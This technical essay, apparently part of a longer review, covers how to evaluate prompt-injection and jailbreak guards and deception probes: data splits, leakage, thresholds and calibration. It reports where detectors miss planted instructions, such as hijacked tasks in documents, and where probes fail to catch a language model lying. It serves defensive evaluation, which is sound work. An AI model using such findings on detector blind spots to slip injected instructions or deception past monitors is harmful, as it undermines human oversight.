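Within a dataset, someone has to decide which rows belong together. The vendor report by Goehausen and Sousa describes a usable procedure:

1. Link rows that come from the same parent prompt, such as the pieces of a long prompt that software has cut up.
2. Link rows whose text overlaps. The measure is the number of five-character sequences that two prompts share, divided by the number that occur in either. A value of about 0.8 or more links them.
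3. Merge linked rows into groups. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong together, even if A and C have little text in common.
4. Assign whole groups to folds, and keep the share of harmful examples as equal as possible across the folds.

Their 12,111 prompts form about 73 million pairs, so they use a hashing method that finds likely matches without comparing every pair.

The last step balances the labels. An earlier version of their report kept groups together but didn't do this, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts could have caused some of the difference from the random split. For example, a guard with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.94 on a fold where 80% of the prompts are harmful and 0.86 on one where 20% are. A developer who averaged F1 over unbalanced folds could mistake that difference for an effect of leakage.

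Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the procedure can miss translations, encoded text and heavy paraphrases. In short prompts, it can miss even a light edit. A 60-character request has 56 five-character sequences, and swapping one six-letter word for another changes ten of them. The two versions then share 46 of 66 sequences, or 0.70, which is too low for the procedure to link them. It misses the same swap in any prompt shorter than about 94 characters.

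Long templates cause the opposite problem. If two different 60-character requests share a 1,000-character jailbreak template, their overlap is about 0.89 and the procedure links them. The same threshold therefore groups short prompts by wording and long ones by attack template, though the developer chose neither. If the procedure finds no links, every row is its own group and the grouped split is just another random split, so equal scores on the grouped and random splits are not evidence about leakage.

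Goehausen and Sousa plan to add embeddings, which can match prompts by meaning. Embeddings make mistakes too, as the doubtful matches in AdvBench suggest. It is more reliable to record the seed request and template when making the rewordings, and use those records in the first step.

### Scoring datasets that have only one label

Holding out whole datasets also complicates scoring. AUC needs both harmful and harmless prompts, so it is undefined for the 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets that contain only one kind.

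Fomin avoided this by pooling all the held-out prompts, but that can make good classifiers look bad because a different probe scored each dataset. Suppose two datasets are the same size and half harmful. The first probe scores its harmful prompts 0.9 and its harmless ones 0.6, while the second scores them 0.5 and 0.1. Each probe ranks its harmful prompts above its harmless ones, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the second dataset's harmful prompts rank below the first's harmless ones.

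Pooling can also make bad classifiers look good. In Fomin's data, only about 2% of the pairs of harmful and harmless prompts come from the same dataset. The rest might pair an attempt to extract a password with an office email, which differ in much more than harm. A probe that ranked all of those pairs correctly and guessed at random on pairs from the same dataset would have a pooled AUC of 0.99.

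A shared set of harmless prompts lets David and Fomin compute an AUC for all nine of their benchmarks that contain attacks, even though only four of those have harmless prompts of their own. Because the harmless prompts stay the same, it is easier to compare one added instruction with another. David and Fomin trust the differences between instructions more than the AUCs themselves, because the probes' scores may still be on different scales.

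The choice of method can change a result. On Qwen, the instruction to read the message carefully appeared to add 2.4 points of AUC within the four mixed benchmarks, but only 0.8 points across all nine with the shared set. Under either method, large changes on individual benchmarks can also cancel out in the average. On Llama, the same instruction lowered the average by only 0.4 points, but it raised the AUC on Deepset from 80.0% to 88.7% and lowered it on Mosscap from 82.8% to 63.4%. Developers should therefore publish the result for each held-out unit along with the average.

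### How much information rewordings add

Rewordings reduce a test's effective size, as repeated brain recordings from the same 30 people do. Survey statisticians measure the reduction with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per scenario. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the guard's results are within a scenario. It is 0 if the guard's success on one wording doesn't help predict its success on the others, and 1 if the guard gets all wordings of a scenario right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

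Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts from 50 scenarios, 20 for each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the test carries as much information as about 95 independent prompts. If the guard scores 80%, the standard error is 4.1 points instead of the 1.3 points from the usual formula, which treats all 1,000 prompts as independent. The 95% margin of error grows from 2.5 points to 8.

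Adding more rewordings of the same scenarios would hardly help. With 10,000 prompts from the same 50 scenarios, the test would still be only about as informative as 100 independent prompts. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 scenarios would make them as informative as 333 independent prompts.

Real scenarios differ in size, and nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the results themselves:

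clustered error² = usual error² + (1/n²) × [sum over pairs in the same group of (score − average) × (other score − average)]

The sum counts each pair in both orders, and n is the number of questions. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller tried this on three benchmarks with models from Anthropic. The last column in the table comes from putting those results into the design-effect formula, assuming that all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

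| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |

MGSM most closely resembles a set of reworded prompts, because each group is one problem in several translations. But these benchmarks test ability, so ρ for a guard could be higher or lower.

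Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that clustered intervals, like the usual ones, were too narrow when there was little data. For example, if a guard catches all 30 independent attacks in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a 95% interval of about 89% to 99.9%. For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

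These corrections also affect comparisons between guards. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for such calculations and applies it to a public comparison of language models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

The units treated as independent when calculating uncertainty should match the claim. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC, using a method that treats 105,034 prompts as independent. That is reasonable for claims about more prompts from the same 17 datasets, but not for claims about new datasets. The 17 held-out accuracies average 80.6%, with a standard error of about four percentage points based on their spread. Treating the prompts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.1 points. The four-point estimate still relies on the assumption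 that the datasets are a random sample of possible sources, which they aren't.

### Tasks, tools and interfaces

Tests for AI agents can be split by more kinds of unit, because an agent can meet a new task, tool or environment. Zheng and colleagues held out similar tools and saw little change in their guard's scores. The most direct evidence on tasks comes from *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to act safely rather than guards to label actions.

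In one experiment, a small Llama model learned to use customer-management software by copying GPT-5.2. The researchers made 30 task templates, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number, and filled each with nine sets of details. They trained the model on 24 templates and kept six for testing. They also held back two of the nine versions of each training template to test known tasks with new details.

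One model copied a teacher with safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering an invalid phone number, and the other copied a teacher without them. Error is the percentage of a model's actions that differ from its teacher's.

In a second experiment, neural networks learned to fly a simulated drone to 30 targets, and the researchers tested them on ten others. One safe teacher avoided forbidden zones, and another coped with disturbances such as wind. Error here is the scaled distance between the network's control signals and the teacher's, so the drone rows can be compared only with each other.

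| Agent and teacher | Error on known tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software, safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Software, no safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Drone, avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Drone, copes with disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Drone, ignores safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |

The two software agents did about equally well on known tasks. On new tasks, error rose by 9.5 points for the safe agent and 1.2 points for the other. A test that randomly mixed all versions of all 30 tasks would not have shown this difference.

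Slutzky and colleagues think the cause is partly the training and partly safety itself. For a simple class of control problems, they prove that the best safe controller can change much more sharply from one task to the next than the best controller that ignores safety. When it does, what an agent learns on one task is less useful on a similar one. The proof requires several technical conditions, and its lower bound isn't always high enough to show that the safe controller changes more sharply, though it always did in their simulations.

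In the software experiment, an action counts as correct only if it exactly matches the teacher's. The safe teacher writes warnings to the user, so a suitable warning in different words counts as an error. The agent may have learned the teacher's wording on known tasks, so some of the 9.5 points could reflect phrasing instead of unsafe behaviour. All 30 tasks also use the same software, so the experiment doesn't test a new environment.

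The same harmful situation can also reach a guard through different interfaces. A plan to leak customer data might appear in a user's request, a chatbot's reply or the log of an agent's actions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 cases from public safety datasets into 8,482 training examples, including conversations and logs from single and multiple agents. A random split of these examples would put versions of nearly every case in both the training and test sets. But about half of the agent logs are safe, and most cases apparently have both safe and unsafe logs, so recognising the case wouldn't reveal the label the way it does with reworded harmful requests.

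They distinguish five ways a test can be new: in its interface type, log format, safety policy, combination of familiar elements, or content. Their tests cover log formats and policies. They fine-tuned a small version of Qwen3Guard on the new examples and compared it with the original on three outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What is new | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Format of agent logs | 9.8 | 66.4 |
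| PolicyGuardBench | Policy that the agent must follow | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench | Policy that the conversation must follow | 56.7 | 74.9 |

The original guard had an F1 of 75 to 85 on four sets of ordinary prompts, so good performance on prompts is a poor guide to performance on agent logs. The scores after training are harder to judge because, if half of ATBench's logs are unsafe, a guard that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 66.7, slightly higher than the new guard's.

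The benefit of familiar material can be narrow. In a further experiment, Pham and colleagues added examples based on PolicyGuardBench's own training policies. F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by less than half a point on the other two.

Pham and colleagues also removed one type of interface at a time from the training data. Without single-agent logs, F1 on ATBench fell by only about four points, but the guard probably learned much the same thing from the logs of several agents working together, which remained in training. They make no claim about new tools or subjects. ATBench probably changes the tasks and tools along with the log format, so its score can't isolate the effect of the format. They could test that effect more cleanly with their own data by training without either kind of agent log, then comparing the guard's results on logs of cases it saw as prompts with its results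 on logs of the 100 cases they set aside for tuning.

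## Which decisions about a guard change with the split

A held-out score is worth measuring when it changes a decision: which model to use, where to set the alarm threshold, whether one detector is enough, or what to tell customers.

### Four language models under two splits

Fomin trained probes on four language models and measured their AUC under both kinds of test.

| Language model | AUC, random folds | AUC, each dataset left out in turn |
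|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Under random folds, the four models score within 0.003 of each other and Llama ranks last. When datasets are held out, their scores span 0.091 and Llama ranks second. Qwen-3.5-2B is the worst of the four on held-out datasets, but a developer who saw only the random folds might sensibly pick it, because there it appears to match a model 13 times its size and it costs far less to run.

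It is less certain which model ranks first. Gemma leads Llama by only 0.008, and Fomin chose each model's layer by its held-out accuracy, so luck may have raised either score slightly. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Llama leads, with 81.8% of held-out prompts correct against 76.2% for the better of two Gemma probes. Model size is also a poor guide to performance, since a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a held-out AUC of 0.910, no better than the 8B model's.

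The choice between raw activations and sparse-autoencoder features also depends on the model. On held-out datasets, raw activations were more accurate for Llama (81.8% to 74.5%), while sparse features were more accurate for Gemma (76.2% to 68.3%). One dataset, BIPIA, accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 points separating the two methods on Llama. It supplies 15,000 of the 105,034 prompts, and the raw probe got 63.1% of its prompts right, compared with 26.1% for the sparse probe. A developer whose guard will never read emails, code or tables with hidden instructions could ignore most of the Llama difference.

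### When the guard with the lower held-out score is better

The held-out ranking isn't automatically the right one. Suppose guard A gets 99% right on seen scenarios and 70% on new ones, while guard B gets 95% and 85%. A leads by 4 points on seen scenarios and B by 15 on new ones, so with a seen share of s, A is more accurate in use only if:

0.04 × s > 0.15 × (1 − s), which means s > 0.15 / 0.19, or about 79%

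Guard A scores four points higher than guard B on a random split with many wordings per scenario, but B scores 15 points higher when the test scenarios are held out. An operator who expects 60% of prompts to come from seen scenarios should choose B, which would get 91.0% of prompts right, compared with 87.4% for A.

The break-even point is only as precise as the held-out scores, which are often imprecise because they come from few scenarios. If B's true lead on new scenarios is 5 points, A does better overall when the seen share is above 56%. If B's lead is 25 points, the seen share must be above 86%.

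Sometimes the break-even point is so high that a rough estimate of the seen share is enough. When Majhi and colleagues compared classifiers, LightGBM's recall was 0.4 points higher than DeBERTa's on mixed sources and 21.9 points lower on new ones. LightGBM would catch more attacks only if more than 98% of them resembled its training sources. But DeBERTa also flagged more harmless prompts, so comparing the two fairly requires setting their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate.

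Fomin made that adjustment when comparing the Llama probe with PromptGuard 2, and it reversed part of the result. At its default threshold, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks in held-out datasets and PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5%, but the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts and PromptGuard 2 only 0.4%. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until it also flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks.

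### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

To limit false alarms to 1%, a developer typically scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold just above 99% of the scores. The false-alarm rate can change if new harmless prompts score differently. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve, and the whole curve shifts up by one standard deviation for new prompts. The 1% threshold would then flag about 9% of them, and a 5% threshold would flag about 26%. If attack scores rise by the same amount, AUC stays the same and does not reflect the increase in false alarms.

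Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured this for three released detectors: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of PromptGuard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in Deepset and kept it for all the other data. The other data included a jailbreak collection, BIPIA's emails and tables with and without planted instructions, and NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing typical attack words. Some BIPIA attacks insert a scam or misinformation, and others hijack the task, for example by making the model answer in emoji.

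| Data | Number of texts | ProtectAI v2 | PromptGuard 2, 86M | PromptGuard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | |
| Deepset (used to set the threshold) | 399 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak collection | 398 | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| BIPIA documents | 778 | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| NotInject | 339 | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Deepset | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
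| Jailbreak collection | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| BIPIA, scams and misinformation | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| BIPIA, hijacked tasks | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The other datasets were not used to set the thresholds, but some may be in the detectors' training data. Each threshold also depends on only about four high-scoring Deepset prompts, so by chance alone the true rate on more prompts of the same kind could be roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. That is still far below most of the rates on other data.

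Prompts from real users cause the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* tests MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. The study set the threshold so that MTK would flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, which also supplies some of the reference prompts. With that threshold, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, depending on the language model.

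The evidence closest to a held-out scenario split comes from a detector that compares an AI agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved and treats close similarity as a sign that a planted instruction is spreading. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) set a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies. On 192 replies to new request templates, the detector produced 15 false alarms for one language model and 69 for another. It had produced none in an earlier test, where the replies used for setting the threshold and those used for testing shared templates. The new test also changed the format of the records, so the templates may not be the only cause.

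Thresholds sometimes carry over, as ProtectAI v2's did to the jailbreak collection. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports on probes for models that take images and text. Transferred thresholds exceeded the 5% target for false alarms in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for another, with rates of up to 79%. A developer can't tell whether a transferred threshold will meet the target without harmless data from the new source.

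### Thresholds from random folds

Random folds can hide the problem because every fold contains the same sources. Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold with the best F1 for each of their five folds and got 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. These thresholds span 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they describe them as tightly clustered and take this as a sign that there was no leakage. Even identical thresholds wouldn't rule out leakage, since all five folds could leak equally.

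The folds' F1 scores were nearly identical, between 98.5% and 98.7%, so F1 was a poor basis for choosing a threshold. The false-positive rate depended much more on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector had an F1 of 98.7% and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. At the stricter threshold behind the headline result, F1 was 97.4% and the false-positive rate was 1.0%. At these rates, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would have 10,000 false alarms instead of 42,000. Goehausen and Sousa fitted the stricter threshold to a target of 1.0%, so that figure doesn't predict the false-positive rate on a new source.

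### Resetting the threshold

An operator can keep a guard's false-positive rate near its target by setting the threshold on harmless prompts from the setting where the guard will be used. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), two probes with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless SafeGuard prompts flagged 27% and 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Setting the thresholds on half of XSTest's safe prompts brought the rate on the other half back to about 5%. This works for any scoring method, even a poor one, because the two halves are random samples of the same prompts.

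Operators may not need labels to set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic flags between 0.9% and 1.0% of harmless prompts. Measuring recall still takes labelled attacks, and recall often falls when the threshold rises. *Beyond AUROC* reports that MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 across 12 types of attack was 96.5% with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with a threshold set on real users' prompts.

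For one of those types, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. The attacks had similar scores, and the threshold for the 5.4% rate happened to be just above most of those scores.

No threshold can cleanly separate harmful from harmless texts when their scores overlap. Biswas reset ProtectAI v2's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of BIPIA's own harmless documents, and the detector then missed more than 98% of both kinds of BIPIA attack. Before the reset, it caught about a third of the attacks only because its threshold was loose enough to also flag 40% of the harmless documents.

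Biswas contrasts this with a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly whether a text contains an injection. On the hijacking attacks, the model had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% at the Deepset threshold, which Biswas attributes entirely to a misplaced threshold. That may be right, since the model flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, which leaves room to lower the threshold. But Biswas doesn't report the model's recall after resetting the threshold, and the MTK result shows that a high AUC doesn't guarantee good recall at a low false-positive rate.

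Developers also need to be careful with calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the actual share of attacks. For the larger PromptGuard 2 on BIPIA's scams and misinformation, the error was 0.062. But only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a detector that gave every text a probability of zero would have an error of 0.072. Biswas proposes measuring the error on attacks alone, which gives 0.907. That is also hard to interpret, because a detector that gave every text the true base rate of 7% would be perfectly calibrated overall and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. Recall at a stated false-positive rate is more useful than either error.

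### One deception probe or sixteen

If a guard does badly on some kinds of attack, a developer might build a separate detector for each kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this on probes that detect when a language model is being deceptive. They trained each probe to tell whether the model was repeating a fact under an honest or a dishonest instruction. The standard probe used a general instruction to be deceptive, and another 16 used instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B.

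| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate validation replies | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen by its score on that dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.032 is close to a held-out result, because the validation replies used for the choice came from only three of the ten datasets, and those replies weren't reused in the test.

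The gain of 0.108 is the most that choosing among these probes could achieve. Natarajan and colleagues ran every targeted probe on each dataset and kept the highest score, which requires the labels that a deployed detector is supposed to supply. Picking the highest of many scores also inflates the result by chance. On the smallest dataset, with 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.08, so the highest AUC among 16 independent probes of this kind would average about 0.64. Real probes tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

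Almost a third of the 0.108 gain comes from one dataset, in which the model is under pressure to lie about known facts. AUC on that dataset rose from 0.374 to 0.697, but 0.374 is worse than chance, and reversing the standard probe's answers would have given 0.626.

Two further tests suggest that part of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best targeted probe on a random half of each dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They don't report the average AUC gain on the second half, so the 0.108 gain has no held-out counterpart. They also generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe made for each kind beat the standard probe on 12 of these datasets and was among the top three probes on eight. This supports using targeted probes when the operator knows what kind of deception to expect, but it doesn't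 show that the full 0.108 gain is achievable.

Probes trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A developer with only those scores would see no need to choose between kinds of probe.

Instead of adding detectors, it may sometimes be enough to train on a different kind of example. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies was 98.0% accurate on instructed ones. When probes were trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones, the best combination reached 89.3%, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. One probe trained on spontaneous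 lies could therefore cover both kinds. Identifying the kind of lie was harder. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, so a system that first identifies the kind of deception and then picks a matching probe could fail at the first step.

Running every detector at once avoids that step but adds false alarms. Five detectors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts would together flag up to 5%, so keeping the total at 1% might require limiting each to 0.2%, which lowers recall. Extending a single detector can also lower recall. *Beyond AUROC* describes replacing 200 of MTK's reference prompts with examples of the attack that adds a string of characters. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell for both the targeted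 attack and the others, whose average dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds examples of one attack should therefore retest all the others.

### What a developer may claim

Suppose a guard catches 90% of attacks in a test at a false-positive rate of 1%. The claims the developer can make about the guard depend on whether the benchmark was split by scenario or by example.

| Test | Accurate wording |
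|---|---|
| Random split | "Catches 90% of attacks from the same sources as its training data. Some may be rewordings of training prompts." |
| Held-out scenarios | "Catches 90% of attacks that make new requests, in formats and from sources it was trained on." |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | "Catches 90% of attacks on average across 12 datasets, each left out of training in turn. The lowest result was 55%." |
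| Held-out attack type | "Catches 90% of encoded attacks after training on none. We did not test other new types." |
| Public benchmark, training data unknown | "Catches 90% of the attacks in this benchmark. We don't know whether its training data included them." |

None of these results supports the unqualified claim that the guard "catches 90% of attacks". A report should also state what traffic the 1% was measured on, such as "a random sample of last month's harmless traffic". Fomin warns that a small gap between the two kinds of test doesn't guarantee safety, since attackers can adapt.

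Developers often publish a model card, a short document describing how they trained and tested a model. Four entries in the card would let readers judge a held-out score. For Fomin's Llama probe, they might read as follows.

| Entry | Fomin's Llama probe |
|---|---|
| Unit held out | Whole datasets, one at a time |
| Number of groups | 17, of which six contain only attacks and five only harmless text |
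| Worst groups | Caught 42.8% of 400 attacks in HarmBench; flagged 17.4% of 10,000 harmless Enron emails |
| Source of the threshold | Default of 0.5; the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 |

The worst group's score should appear with the group's size, because the lowest score among many small groups can be low by chance. This isn't a concern for HarmBench, where 400 prompts give a standard error of about 2.5 points. The threshold entry should also give the number of harmless examples the threshold is based on.

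The card should also state whether the tested model is the one that customers get. Goehausen and Sousa disclose that their company's deployed detector was trained further on internal data and may perform differently from the published figures. The extra training could make the detector better or worse on new attacks. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the held-out test on the deployed version.
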